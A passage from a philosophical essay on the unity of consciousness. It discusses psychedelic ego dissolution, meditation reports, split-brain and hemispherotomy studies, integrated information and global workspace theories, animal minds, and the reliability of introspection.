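Participants can also nearly always tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, which makes a placebo much less useful. Girn and colleagues think this affects resting scans less than what people report, but studies of ego dissolution need both. Stoliker and colleagues did not blind anyone, and they began scanning eighty minutes after participants took the drug but collected descriptions of the experience at about five hours. Coleman and colleagues collected ratings straight after each scan, which is better but still relies on memory.

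### Letheby and Gerrans on what the self-model holds together

In 2017, the philosophers Chris Letheby and Philip Gerrans proposed an explanation that would make ego dissolution directly relevant to unity. They start from the way the brain groups colour, shape and motion by treating them as features of a single object. According to *A unified model of ketamine’s dissociative and psychedelic properties*, they think the brain makes sense of a person's own experience in a similar way, using a self-model that represents one lasting thing with sensations, feelings, memories and plans as its features.

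The self-model also marks what matters to the organism. When a driver behind Mary sounds a horn, she hears the noise, feels a jolt of alarm and notices that the light has changed. She experiences these as belonging together because they all bear on what *she* has to do next. Psychedelics reduce the brain's confidence in its most general expectations, including the expectation that there is a single self at the centre of things. On a psychedelic, Mary might still hear the horn, perhaps more vividly than usual, but not feel that it had anything to do with her.

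Some independent evidence suggests that relevance to oneself helps the brain combine information. In a 2012 experiment by Jie Sui and colleagues, people learned to associate one plain shape with themselves, one with a friend and one with a stranger. When they later judged whether shapes and labels matched, they were fastest and most accurate with the shape that stood for themselves.

That effect concerns how quickly people match a shape with its label. It is no evidence that without a self-model they wouldn't experience the two together at all. If the self-model were responsible for phenomenal unity, ego dissolution should break experience into fragments. Some reports sound like this. One person, quoted by Day and Zahavi, wrote that "my perception of my body had been entirely scrambled". But this describes scrambled *contents*, a failure of representational unity, and a jumble of sensations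 can still be a single experience.

Many other people describe everything merging. The journalist Michael Pollan, who took the short-acting psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, wrote that his "I" was blown to confetti, yet the terror continued and he still wondered whether this was what death felt like. The terror and the question seem to have been experienced together, without any sense that someone was having them.

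These reports can't rule out disunity, because people have to bring experiences together in memory to describe them. Still, the reports favour the view that phenomenal unity doesn't depend on a sense of self. This counts against any account on which the self is the main thing that connects experiences such as a pain and the sound of birdsong, although Wiese can say that the experienced world is enough to connect them. Letheby and Gerrans's proposal is more convincing as an explanation of why a person's thoughts, feelings and perceptions normally seem to concern the same individual, which is part of the sense of unity.

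### Whether only some parts of the self disappear

Letheby and Gerrans say that people lose the experience of being a single, persisting, immaterial thing that owns and starts their thoughts. Day and Zahavi object, much as Zahavi did to Metzinger, that hardly any leading theorists of self-consciousness define the self this way, and that the definition appeals mainly to people who want to deny that selves exist. If ordinary people don't experience themselves this way to begin with, they can't be reporting the loss of that experience.

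A more modest explanation is that people lose particular ways of representing themselves, and that these differ from person to person. One candidate is the narrative self. Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the narrative self*, argues that people become mature human selves by learning to narrate their own lives, which gives them abilities they need for complicated social relationships. Someone who forgets their name, past and plans for an hour loses the use of this narrative self, but need not lose anything more basic. The other candidate is the bodily self, the sense of having a body and being somewhere.

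Day and Zahavi looked for evidence of these losses in 411 reports by people who had taken 5-MeO-DMT, nearly all from the website Erowid. They found descriptions of ego dissolution in 223 reports. The table shows how many reports described each type of change, and a report could count under more than one type.

| Change described | Share of the 411 reports |
|---|---|
| Losing the sense of where or when one is | 15.6% |
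| Losing the sense of owning or controlling one's body | 9.5% |
| Losing thoughts about oneself, or one's personal identity | 5.6% |
| Losing the sense of owning or controlling one's thoughts | 2.2% |
| A stronger or expanded sense of self | 12.9% |
| "Radically minimal" self-awareness | 16.8% |

The variety fits the modest explanation, and so do the 53 reports of people who felt *more* like themselves, or as if the whole world consisted of their ego. These reports are hard to explain if psychedelics simply weaken one self-model. But the percentages only show what people chose to write down, and someone whose sense of their body vanished may not have mentioned that their life story did too. In a hundred of the reports, the person had taken other drugs at the same time.

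The last row covers the most extreme reports, which could describe a complete loss of self-awareness. Day and Zahavi think the person still has minimal self-awareness in these cases but no longer knows who or what the subject is. Zahavi was always likely to interpret the reports this way, because he has defended the minimal self for years. He also reviewed Day's sorting of the reports and disagreed with none of it.

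### Meditation, pure awareness and cessation

Meditators describe something similar without drugs, and often without terror. Metzinger's *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024) draws on more than five hundred written accounts of what he calls "pure awareness", from a survey he ran with the psychologist Alex Gamma. They received 1,403 usable responses from people in 57 countries, who rated their experience on 92 scales.

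People describe being awake and alert with little or no sense of time, effort, having a body or being a person. Some report this only in silence, when they experienced almost nothing else, and others say it lasted while they looked around or walked. Metzinger thinks these accounts bring us close to the simplest kind of consciousness, and that this consciousness doesn't belong to a self. Many of his respondents say the awareness was somehow aware of itself, which he calls nonegoic self-awareness.

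That phrase brings him closer to Zahavi than one might expect. Day and Zahavi distinguish being conscious of a self from consciousness being acquainted with itself, and they say people who call all consciousness self-consciousness usually mean the second. A meditator who experiences an awareness that knows itself, but no person who has it, seems to have lost the first but kept the second.

The reports also bear on Masrour's claim that every experience must be unified with another experience outside it. Awareness with nothing else in it would be a counterexample, but most reports mention something more, such as silence, space or peace, and Masrour could count these as separate experiences.

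The survey's evidence is limited because the respondents were volunteers who meditate, many of them within traditions that teach that the self is an illusion, so they may have learned what to look for and how to describe it. They were also writing from memory, in some cases about events years earlier.

A few very experienced meditators report *cessation*, in which awareness itself stops for a moment and then returns. In 2023, Avijit Chowdhury and colleagues published brain-wave recordings of 37 cessations in one such meditator, who had more than 23,000 hours of practice. Alpha waves, which are strong in a relaxed person with closed eyes, began to weaken about forty seconds before each cessation and were weakest just after it. The same pattern may not occur in other meditators, and the recordings can't show whether consciousness actually stopped.

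If consciousness stops during a cessation, the cessation is not an example of selfless experience, because there is no experience. This makes other reports of selfless experience harder to interpret. A person who was briefly unconscious and a person who was conscious without any sense of self may both later find no trace of themselves in memory, and either could sincerely say, "There was nobody there."

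### From "I had no self" to experience without self-awareness

Letheby uses Pollan's account and others like it to argue that some experiences involve no self-awareness of any kind. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some people report that they were conscious but had no self.
2. These reports are accurate.
3. By "self", the reporters mean every kind of self-awareness, including the most minimal.
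4. So there can be experience without any self-awareness.

Day and Zahavi dispute the third step. Only one person in their 411 reports explained what they meant by words such as "ego", so nobody can assume that the rest were denying the existence of a self in the detailed sense that philosophers give the term. Millière relied on short extracts from 19 accounts of 5-MeO-DMT, and Letheby on extracts from only two. Both also left out Pollan's remark that he was "grasping at metaphor". Day and Zahavi add that these episodes are often intensely emotional. Terror usually seems to involve a threat to somebody, which makes it difficult to take "there was no self" literally.

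Terror may be weaker evidence than this suggests. A frightened mouse is in danger whether or not it represents itself as the one in danger. If fear can function in an animal with little self-awareness, it might persist in a person who has temporarily lost theirs.

A larger problem is that reports may never be able to show that Zahavi's minimal self is absent. Day and Zahavi hold that if the theory is correct, every conscious state must have a first-personal character. Millière once concluded that 5-MeO-DMT can remove all six forms of self-consciousness that he distinguishes, and he still thinks that such states are selfless. But he now agrees that every conscious state has this first-personal character, though he does not call it self-consciousness. As Day and Zahavi say, their remaining disagreement with him is mostly about words.

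Letheby thinks that Pollan is better placed than anyone else to report on Pollan's experience, but that this is a fact about who has access to the experience and need not show up as a feature of it. Day and Zahavi reply that when I say I have a headache, I rely on different experiential evidence from when I say that you have one. That is true of headaches, but it hardly settles the matter. The difference in evidence could simply be that I feel the pain in one case and not in the other, without the pain having any further quality of being given to me.

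The second step faces an objection about memory. Pollan remembers the episode as something that happened to *him*, which is hard to explain if nobody in the experience seemed to be him. Metzinger raised this puzzle in *Being No One*, noting that an autobiographical report of a selfless state looks self-contradictory.

In their 2022 paper *Selfless Memories*, Millière and the philosopher Albert Newen reply that the objection rests on a mistaken view of memory. Remembering an event involves reconstructing it, and the reconstruction can include a representation of oneself that wasn't part of the original experience. Many people, for example, remember childhood scenes in which they see themselves from outside, though they didn't experience them that way. So Pollan's brain could have stored the terror without any sense of self and added "this happened to me" when he recalled it.

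This answers the charge of contradiction, but it also weakens the reports as evidence, because if memory can add a self to an experience that lacked one, it can presumably also leave out a self that was there. Self-awareness during a chaotic few minutes might be faint, and people don't usually remember faint background features well. Many of the people in Day and Zahavi's collection say they cannot remember or describe what happened, and one recalls losing the ego only "as a pale fact, not a reality". Such a person may know that something extraordinary occurred without being able to recall what it was like.

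Asking people during the episode would avoid relying on memory, but at the peak of 5-MeO-DMT they usually can't answer. A meditator might be able to press a button on noticing that the sense of self had gone, but noticing this means thinking about one's own state of mind, which is a form of self-awareness.

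## What disconnected brains show about how minds are joined

Reports of ego dissolution suggest that experience can stay whole while the sense of self fades, so something other than the self-model probably joins it. The brain's wiring is the obvious candidate. After surgery that cuts little more than one bundle of fibres, the patients with the clearest disconnection don't combine TAX and ABLE into one word. These cases don't show how much of the bundle a unified mind needs or what the fibres have to do. Two of the best-known theories of consciousness suggest answers.

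### One workspace or two

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the *global workspace theory*. As *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* describes it, many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and a small "workspace" holds the most significant information for a few seconds. Information in the workspace becomes available to the brain's other systems, and on this theory, this availability makes it conscious. Two contents are unified because they are in the workspace together, so the theory most directly explains access unity.

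The theory's implications for split-brain patients depend on how many workspaces they have. Wafa (2026), in *Hemispheric disparity theory*, points out that each hemisphere has its own sensory areas and higher-level networks. So TAX could spread widely through the right hemisphere and ABLE through the left, which would give the patient two workspaces with one word in each. Or the hemispheres might still compete for a single workspace, and the words would have to enter it in turn, much as in Bayne's switch model.

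The behavioural evidence is mixed. Wafa reports that split-brain patients can't do a separate spatial attention task with each hemisphere at the same time, and that a demanding task in one hemisphere can affect how well the other performs. The hemispheres therefore seem to compete for one workspace. But the patients can easily draw a rectangle with one hand while drawing a circle with the other, which most people find very hard. Competing for resources also doesn't require sharing information, since two programs on one computer can slow each other down without exchanging data.

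*Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* criticises Baars for not specifying the neural mechanism. Without one, it is hard to say whether a word that has reached every system in one hemisphere, and so about half the brain, has spread widely enough to count as global.

### A rule for counting complexes

Tononi's *integrated information theory* does include a rule for counting. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) compares a person with a digital camera. A sensor made of a million photodiodes, each either on or off, can be in 2^1,000,000 different states, yet nobody thinks it is conscious. Tononi explains that it isn't conscious because the photodiodes don't affect one another. Cutting the sensor into a million pieces wouldn't change how well the camera performs, whereas cutting up a brain is disastrous.

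Tononi measures this difference with a quantity called Φ (phi):

1. Take a group of elements and divide it into two parts, A and B.
2. Replace A's output with random noise, so that A sends every possible pattern equally often, and measure how much information this produces in B. This is the *effective information* from A to B, or EI(A→B).
3. Do the same in the other direction and add the results: EI(A⇄B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).
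4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the group, and find the weakest link. This is the division with the least effective information relative to the most it could carry.
5. Φ is the effective information across the weakest link, in bits.

If two on/off units copy each other, one bit passes each way and Φ is 2 bits. For two photodiodes, Φ is zero. A group is a *complex* if its Φ is above zero and it isn't part of a larger group with a higher Φ. Tononi takes complexes to be the subjects of experience.

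Suppose that each hemisphere alone has a Φ of 40 bits (an invented figure), and that the weakest link in the whole brain always runs between the hemispheres. Φ for the whole brain is then the effective information between them, and cutting the corpus callosum reduces it.

| Φ of the whole brain | Φ of each hemisphere | Complexes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | One: the whole brain |
| 41 | 40 | One: the whole brain |
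| 39 | 40 | Three: each hemisphere, and more weakly the whole brain |
| 2 | 40 | Three: each hemisphere, and very weakly the whole brain |

Tononi built a simple computer model that behaves like this. Two sets of elements stand for the hemispheres, and "callosal" connections join them into one main complex. When Tononi cuts the connections, two smaller complexes replace the main one. A third complex, with a much lower Φ, contains both hemispheres and a "subcortical" element that sends them the same input.

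If complexes are subjects, a split-brain patient contains two full subjects and a very faint third one that spans them. Each subject has a unified experience of its own, so this view is closer to the two-stream model and isn't a form of partial unity. Even the fear could be two separate fears, one in each hemisphere, with a common cause. Tononi suggests that emotional arousal reaches both hemispheres from below the cortex, and on this theory an outside input can affect a complex without being part of it.

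The current version of the theory no longer includes the faint third subject. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium in March 2026, the neuroscientist Christof Koch said that every experience must be definite, so only a system whose Φ is at a maximum can have one. The whole brain in the table, at 39 bits, would then have no experience. Koch concluded that at some moment as the surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres must turn one mind into two.

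Nagel thought that no whole number of minds was right for these patients, and this theory always gives one. But the number changes when hardly anything else does. The hemispheres affect each other almost as much at 39 bits as at 41, so no test of behaviour could tell a patient just before the change from one just after it. One would need strong independent reasons to trust Φ before believing that a second mind had appeared.

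### What a centimetre of fibres can do

In October 2025, Santander, Bekir and colleagues published *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, an imaging study of six adults who had undergone the operation. Four had no corpus callosum left, a fifth kept about 62 per cent of it, and the sixth, BT, passed every bedside test although he had lost about 90 per cent. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, quotes Miller's explanation that the surgeon meant to cut all of BT's corpus callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested.

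The researchers scanned the patients at rest with fMRI and compared them with 100 healthy adults. Petrova's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (2025) describes two of the measures. Functional connectivity between the hemispheres dropped sharply after a complete cut, and networks that normally span both sides were mostly confined to one. The second measure tracked each hemisphere's overall activity from moment to moment. The two hemispheres' activity normally rises and falls together, but it diverged in the four patients with complete cuts.

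The two patients with partial cuts looked almost the same as the healthy adults on both measures. BT's surviving fibres mainly connect visual areas, yet his networks for attention and higher-level thought were also coordinated.

Santander and colleagues suggest that BT's brain rerouted its signals during the six years after surgery. Miller told Fernandez that some networks ran unusually from the front of the brain to the back, possibly to cross at the surviving strip. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study has no series of scans showing the change. Miller suspects that most of the change happens in the first year, and the team has begun to follow patients over time.

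The result is less mysterious given the capacity of the remaining fibres. The corpus callosum has an estimated 200 to 250 million fibres. If they were evenly spread, BT would have kept 20 to 25 million, whereas each optic nerve has only about a million. A small remnant could carry a great deal of information, provided that the rest of the brain can send information to it.

Miller also asked whether there is a critical number of fibres, and whether unified consciousness is all or nothing. Results from the six patients don't settle either question. Each patient had none of the corpus callosum intact, about a tenth of it, or more than half of it, so any threshold would lie in the first tenth. A steep but gradual improvement over the same range would fit the results equally well.

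Koch nevertheless thinks that the patients support integrated information theory, which places the basis of everyday experience towards the back of the cortex, where BT's remaining fibres connect the two sides. But a workspace theorist would also expect one workspace in BT and could accept two after a complete cut. A patient who had kept only a centimetre of the corpus callosum at the front would be a better test. Workspace theorists usually give the front of the brain a large role, so they should expect such a patient to do at least as well as BT, whereas Koch should expect the back of the cortex to stay divided. Rerouting could blur this difference, and such patients may be hard to find, since the surgeons in the German cases cut from front to back.

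### What matching activity can't show

*Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a study of six other callosotomy patients, found that networks for the senses were often still active on both sides, while networks for more abstract functions were often active on only one. The hemispheres may still communicate through structures below the cortex, or they may be active together without communicating because both are responding to the same thing.

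Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* by scanning eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, at rest and during fifteen minutes of films. Connectivity between the hemispheres rose during the films, including in networks beyond those for sensation and movement. But the film was reaching both hemispheres, and two strangers watching the same film in different cities would presumably show some matching activity too, without sharing an experience.

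BT's scans are more persuasive because he can also name what his left hand feels. This shows that information crosses between his hemispheres, and the scans suggest how widely. Together, his behaviour and the scans establish access unity but not phenomenal unity. It is natural to infer that his experiences are also phenomenally unified, since nothing in his behaviour suggests otherwise.

The scans can't measure Φ either. Tononi defines effective information by what would happen if one part of the system sent every possible signal, but a resting scan records only the signals the brain happens to send. Tononi says spontaneous activity could substitute for this measure in an isolated system, but a person in a scanner isn't isolated.

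One large study has directly tested both theories, in people with intact brains. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) included Tononi, Koch and the leading workspace theorist Stanislas Dehaene among its authors. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the study used three recording methods on 256 participants, and that both sides agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing.

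Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a stimulus disappeared. No burst occurred, although the same sites had responded strongly when the stimulus appeared. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised, but the researchers found no such sustained synchrony.

The second failure matters more for unity. If experience becomes unified in the back of the cortex, areas there should have kept interacting, and synchrony was the agreed sign that they did. Either they interact in some way that the recordings missed, or lasting synchrony isn't needed for a unified experience. If it isn't, synchrony between BT's hemispheres would be weaker evidence about his experience than it appears, though fMRI tracks slow changes in blood flow and may be measuring something different. The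 test didn't refute either theory, and Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict, but it is a reason not to rely on either theory to count the minds in a split brain.

### A hemisphere cut off inside the skull

Some children have seizures that start in a badly damaged hemisphere and don't respond to drugs. In a *hemispherotomy*, surgeons cut the connections between that hemisphere, or a large part of it, and the rest of the brain, including the thalamus and brainstem. They leave the disconnected tissue in the skull with its blood supply. It can no longer control movement, and it receives no sensory input except, in some cases, smell. The other hemisphere continues to support the child's consciousness.

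In 2020, Bayne, Anil Seth and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", conscious activity in brain tissue that has no contact with the world. An isolated hemisphere might have something like dreams, which nobody could report. This possibility is a problem for Bayne because he counts subjects by counting organisms, so a dreaming hemisphere and a waking one would be one subject with two unconnected experiences. The switch model wouldn't solve this problem, because the hemispheres would no longer share the deep structures that are supposed to let consciousness move between them.

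Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after this surgery. In only eight had damage to the isolated hemisphere largely spared the default mode network. Activity in the network's regions still rose and fell together in those eight, but it had lost much of its normal opposition to activity in the rest of the cortex. Two of the 26 had also been scanned before the operation, and each had one network across both hemispheres before it and two separate networks afterwards.

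Bauer and colleagues consider this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Its necessity is doubtful, however. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, point out that psychedelics can disrupt the network while experience stays vivid, and that it can persist in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma.

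Colombo's group, which included Bayne, Seth and Massimini, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten awake children before the operation and again between seven months and three years after it. The operation disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and only the rear part of one in the other three. The researchers measured how steeply signal strength falls from slow brain waves to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking people.

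After surgery, it became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children, and large slow waves appeared there. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the connected hemisphere looked awake, while the isolated cortex fell between the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, the third being the deepest. The match with sleep wasn't exact. The slow waves were smaller and longer than those of normal sleep, and the isolated cortex had no spindles, which are brief bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus.

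This is fairly good evidence that an isolated hemisphere has little or no experience. It isn't conclusive, because people woken from the deepest sleep report having had no experience in only about 70 per cent of cases, and some people with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome are conscious despite strong slow waves. Colombo and colleagues suggest stimulating the isolated cortex with magnetic pulses and recording its response. If the pathway for smell is intact, researchers could also check whether the isolated cortex distinguishes familiar odours from new ones.

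The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other side, yet it didn't slow down significantly. Colombo and colleagues infer that the slowing comes mainly from losing input from below the cortex. In split-brain patients, both hemispheres keep that input, which is presumably why both stay awake. This weakens one of Bayne's reasons for thinking that these patients have a single stream. The deep structures may be necessary for consciousness without carrying its contents from one side to the other, so they could sustain two separate streams. Tononi compares the brainstem's role to that of an external on-switch.

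### Animals with little or no corpus callosum

If unity requires a large corpus callosum, most vertebrates have divided minds. In 2020, the philosopher Jonathan Birch and the psychologists Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed describing each species along five dimensions instead of ranking animals from less to more conscious. The dimensions are the richness of its sensory experience, the richness of its good and bad feelings, its experience of itself, and the unity of its experience at a time and over time. An animal could have very detailed vision but only slightly unified experience.

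Degrees of unity are clearest for access, because a researcher could estimate what share of the information reaching one side of an animal's brain can guide the other. Degrees of phenomenal unity are harder to interpret. They might mean that only some pairs of experiences are unified, which is partial unity, or that the animal's experience is unified only some of the time. Koch's version of integrated information theory allows neither within a single mind, so at any moment a crow would have either one unified mind or more than one.

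Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, assume that crows, ravens and jays are conscious and apply the five dimensions to them. A bird's eyes are on the sides of its head, so each eye mostly sees a different scene, and each sends its signals to the opposite hemisphere. The right hemisphere responds to novelty and takes over in distressing situations, while the left handles learned categories in calmer situations. Which eye a bird turns towards an event often depends on what the event is.

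This resembles a laboratory test of a split-brain patient, but the comparison is imperfect. The patient's brain developed with a corpus callosum and then lost that connection, whereas a bird's brain develops without one and has other, smaller bundles between its hemispheres. People born without a corpus callosum usually don't have the full disconnection syndrome, apparently because their brains develop other routes, so they may be better models for birds than people whose brains were surgically divided in adulthood. Blue jays also become worse at noticing things at the edge of their view when they are searching for well-hidden food. This suggests that they have a limited supply of attention for the whole scene, but as with the patients, sharing a resource doesn't show that experience is shared.

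Only placental mammals have a corpus callosum, but we can use the date it evolved to work out when minds became unified only if we already know that unity depends on it. De Weerd and Dung (2025) make a more general version of this point in *How to Live in the Moment*. They criticise accounts of consciousness, including those of Veit and Godfrey-Smith, that treat the evolutionary past as an independent source of evidence, and argue that the main evidence has to come from humans and other living animals. They also accept that other animals may produce consciousness by different mechanisms from ours, so a bird's hemispheres could be joined in a way that no human patient would reveal.

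The octopus is a more extreme case, with roughly two thirds of its neurons in its arms. A severed arm still reacts to touch, but this doesn't show that each arm has some experience of its own. A human leg can also pull away from a painful touch when an injury has cut off the lower spinal cord from the brain, and few people think that the cord feels anything. Octopuses can learn to guide a single arm to a target they can see, so some information passes from the eyes to the arm through the central brain. On Tononi's theory, the number of subjects in an octopus would depend on whether the neurons in an arm integrate more information among themselves than the arm and the brain do together, which nobody has measured.

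## Whether a mind can seem unified without being so

Unlike octopuses, people can say whether their experience is unified, and nearly all say that it is. These reports are Bayne's main evidence for the Unity Thesis. But split-brain patients say the same, including DDC, who was confident about comparisons he couldn't make. So a person might feel unified and be wrong. On a more ambitious view, this mistake would be almost impossible, because representing your experiences as all belonging to one subject is what makes them unified.

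### Why a thought can't join other thoughts

Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, argued against the ambitious view, starting from the German physicist Georg Lichtenberg's objection that Descartes was entitled only to "there is thinking going on", not to "I think". The philosopher Bernard Williams replied that Lichtenberg's wording leaves something out. If there is a thought that it's raining and, at the same moment, a thought that it's Tuesday, one person might be thinking both, or two people might be thinking one each. "There is thinking going on" fits either case.

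Perhaps the thoughts could settle the matter themselves if each included a label showing whose it was. Hurley's "just more content" argument is that no label would help:

1. Two experiences that occur at the same time may be unified, or they may belong to separate streams. Something has to settle which.
2. Suppose that a further thought settles it, such as "these experiences are all mine".
3. That thought is one more conscious content alongside the others.
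4. Two separate streams could each contain a thought with exactly that content.
5. So we can ask of this thought, as of any other, which experiences it is unified with, and its content doesn't give the answer.
6. So something outside the contents of consciousness has to settle which experiences are unified.

If a split-brain patient had two streams of consciousness, one might contain TAX and the thought "everything I see is mine", and the other ABLE and the same thought. Neither thought would bring TAX and ABLE together. A more specific thought wouldn't help either, because both streams could include "I am the one and only Susan Hurley".

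Consistent contents aren't enough for unity either. If one report is of a single red light and another is of a single green light in the same place, the two experiences are presumably not unified. But Mary's thought that it's a good day is consistent with what the pedestrian sees, even though they are different people.

Hurley also considers a simpler proposal, that we need no general principle and can just check, for each pair of experiences, whether there is an awareness of both together. She replies that this leaves some questions open. If a patient is aware of TAX with a fear and of ABLE with a fear, checking won't reveal whether there is one fear or two that feel alike. Either something outside experience determines the answer, or there is no answer.

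The argument shows only that a representation of unity can't create unity merely by having that content. The brain may still help produce unity, and Hurley's own candidates for the outside factor include differences between brains.

### Two ways for a constructivist to reply

One reply is that there is nothing further to settle. Parfit wrote that unity needs no deep explanation, since it is simply a fact that experiences can occur together. This takes unity for granted, so it doesn't help someone who thinks the brain constructs it. Dennett's position helps them more, because he doubts that there is always a fact about what a person experienced beyond what they go on to judge and do.

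Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne illustrate the doubt with events about ten metres away. Sound takes some 30 milliseconds to travel that far, but the eyes respond more slowly than the ears by roughly the same amount, so the light and the sound become available in the brain at about the same time. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel worked out this distance from how quickly people pressed a button after a light or a sound. Dennett and Kinsbourne ask why the button press should determine whether two signals count as simultaneous. If nothing in the brain marks the moment at which a signal becomes conscious, there may be no fact about whether a flash and a bang were experienced together, in which case someone who judges that they were can't be mistaken.

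Hurley allows this way out but thinks it has an implication that is hard to accept. If there is no fact about whether a patient has one fear or two, then it is indeterminate which experiences exist, not only how they are joined. Dennett would probably accept that. The greater weakness of his position is that his examples concern fractions of a second. Mary hears the song and feels the wheel for minutes, and uncertainty about a few dozen milliseconds gives no reason to doubt that there is a fact about whether those two experiences are unified.

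A better reply is that unity depends on how the brain uses its representation of one self. Two shops become one business by sharing a bank account and ordering their stock together, not by both hanging up signs that read "one family business". In the same way, the brain might use a single self-model to keep track of Mary's sore foot, the horn behind her and her plan to turn left, and draw on it whenever she speaks or acts. Two streams could each contain the thought "these are all mine", but they couldn't both rely on one such model and remain cut off from each other.

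Hurley suggests understanding unity in broadly functional terms, though she doesn't specify the criteria. She imagines a person born without a corpus callosum who has always used eye and body movements to bring information from the two hemispheres together. She thinks this person's consciousness could be unified, even if the same movements in a patient whose corpus callosum was recently cut only carried messages between two streams of consciousness. Making the first person stare at a fixed point in a laboratory might then temporarily divide their consciousness, as surgery could.

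The argument doesn't refute this reply, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the ambitious view. If using the model joins experiences, their unity doesn't depend on whether the model depicts one self or several. People with dissociative identity disorder represent themselves as several, yet memory tests show information crossing between their identities. DDC has the impression of one whole scene but can't compare its halves.

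Believing that you are one person may still increase access unity, and believing that you are divided may reduce it. Patients who think a memory belongs to someone else, for example, may never look for it. These would be ordinary causal effects, if they occur, and they leave open whether phenomenal unity changes too.

### Three doubts about introspection

If feeling unified doesn't make a person unified, the feeling is only evidence of unity, and its value depends on how well people can observe their own experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons to doubt introspection on this question: it may take in too little, fail to detect disunity, and unify the experiences it examines.

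Sperling's letter-grid experiment is the usual evidence that introspection misses some of what is in the mind. A tone told viewers which row to report, but only after the letters had disappeared. They must therefore still have had information about nine or ten of the twelve letters when it sounded, roughly twice as many as they could report when asked for the whole grid.

Bayne's *Motivating the Unity Thesis* treats a bottleneck in introspection as the most plausible explanation, with viewers experiencing most of the letters in detail but able to introspect only some at a time. If so, they could not have checked whether their detailed experiences of all three rows were unified. Their failure to introspect two parts of the grid together is some reason to think those experiences weren't unified, but their ability to introspect either part is some reason to think they were, since separate experiences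 would be unlikely to reach the same systems. Bayne gives more weight to the second reason, because the amount of detail explains the failure. He would count it as evidence of disunity if people failed to introspect two experiences together when the combined content was small enough to fit through the bottleneck.

However, the experiment shows only that the viewers' brains took in more information than the viewers could report. The brain may have registered most of the letters unconsciously, with the tone determining which ones became clearly conscious. In that case, the viewers had no detailed experience that they could not introspect, and their impression of having seen more than they could name was either vague or partly wrong.

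Other experiments suggest that people overestimate how much they experience. In a 1996 experiment, more than half the viewers failed to notice two cowboys in a picture swapping heads during an eye movement, although they had been told to expect changes. Bayne points out that noticing a change requires comparing two experiences as well as having them. He adds that introspection could mislead us about how much we experience without misleading us about how it is organised. This is fair, since someone can misjudge how many people are in a room and still be right that they are all in one room.

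The worry that people might not notice disunity in their own consciousness comes from Hurley's case of a person with two streams of consciousness whose contents are exactly the same. Bayne thinks the case depends on the streams being duplicates. He says that if one stream contained a sight and a sound, and the other contained the same sight and a pain, the person would have introspective reason to deny that their experience was unified.

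A person with two separate streams of consciousness probably could not discover the division by introspection. Introspection within either stream would reveal only that stream's experiences, all of them unified, with no sign that anything was missing. To notice a mismatch, the person would have to compare the two streams, which their separation would prevent. One stream could therefore contain the word TAX and the other ABLE without the person noticing. For this reason, split-brain patients' reports of feeling unchanged are weak evidence that their consciousness is unified.

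Evidence against two streams in ordinary people has to come mainly from behaviour. Someone whose streams had different contents would sometimes fail to combine information that other people combine easily. Roland Puccetti and Joseph Bogen avoided this test by proposing that everyone has two streams with essentially the same contents, one in each hemisphere, and that split-brain surgery only reveals them. Bayne answers that the patients' failures are striking because the rest of us don't share them. He also says that matching areas in the two hemispheres may work as a unit and support one experience, which is plausible because an intact corpus callosum connects them.

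The last doubt is the refrigerator-light problem, that introspection may create the unity it seems to find. Bayne's earlier reply was that we have no particular reason to suspect this. He also thinks that people are constantly aware of their own experience in the background, so introspection is less unusual than the objection assumes. Schwitzgebel is less confident. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* (2026), he suggests that some human processes may be only partly unified, and that introspection and memory tend to impose unity afterwards.

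Bayne thinks a modified version of the problem is the most serious objection to his argument. Perhaps unity depends on abilities that usually accompany introspection, such as working memory or the ability to think of oneself as "I". It would then be most likely to fail in delirium, dreaming and the minimally conscious state, where people are least able to report it. He has only a "hunch" that unity needs little of either ability. He concludes that the thesis should be presumed true until shown to be false, but that the argument from introspection is weaker the further a person is from normal wakefulness.

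That position is sensible for an alert adult who is attending to their experience. It gives much less support to the claim that the same adult's experience is unified while they drive home thinking about something else.

### One faint light and three answers

The psychologist Anthony Marcel claimed to have found disunity in people with intact brains. In *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?* (1994), a commentary on Hurley, he describes an experiment he had published the year before. Ten people had to judge whether a barely visible light had come on during the one-second interval between two sounds. They knew where it would appear. On each trial they answered quickly in three ways, by blinking, pressing a button and speaking.

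In some blocks of trials, Marcel asked them to report whether they were aware of the light. In others, he asked them to guess whether it had come on, regardless of what they were aware of. The table shows how often they answered "yes" in the reporting blocks.

| Answer | Early blocks, light on | Early blocks, no light | Later blocks, light on | Later blocks, no light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blink | 65% | 37.5% | 77.5% | 30% |
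| Button | 62.5% | 42.5% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Voice | 55% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 40% |

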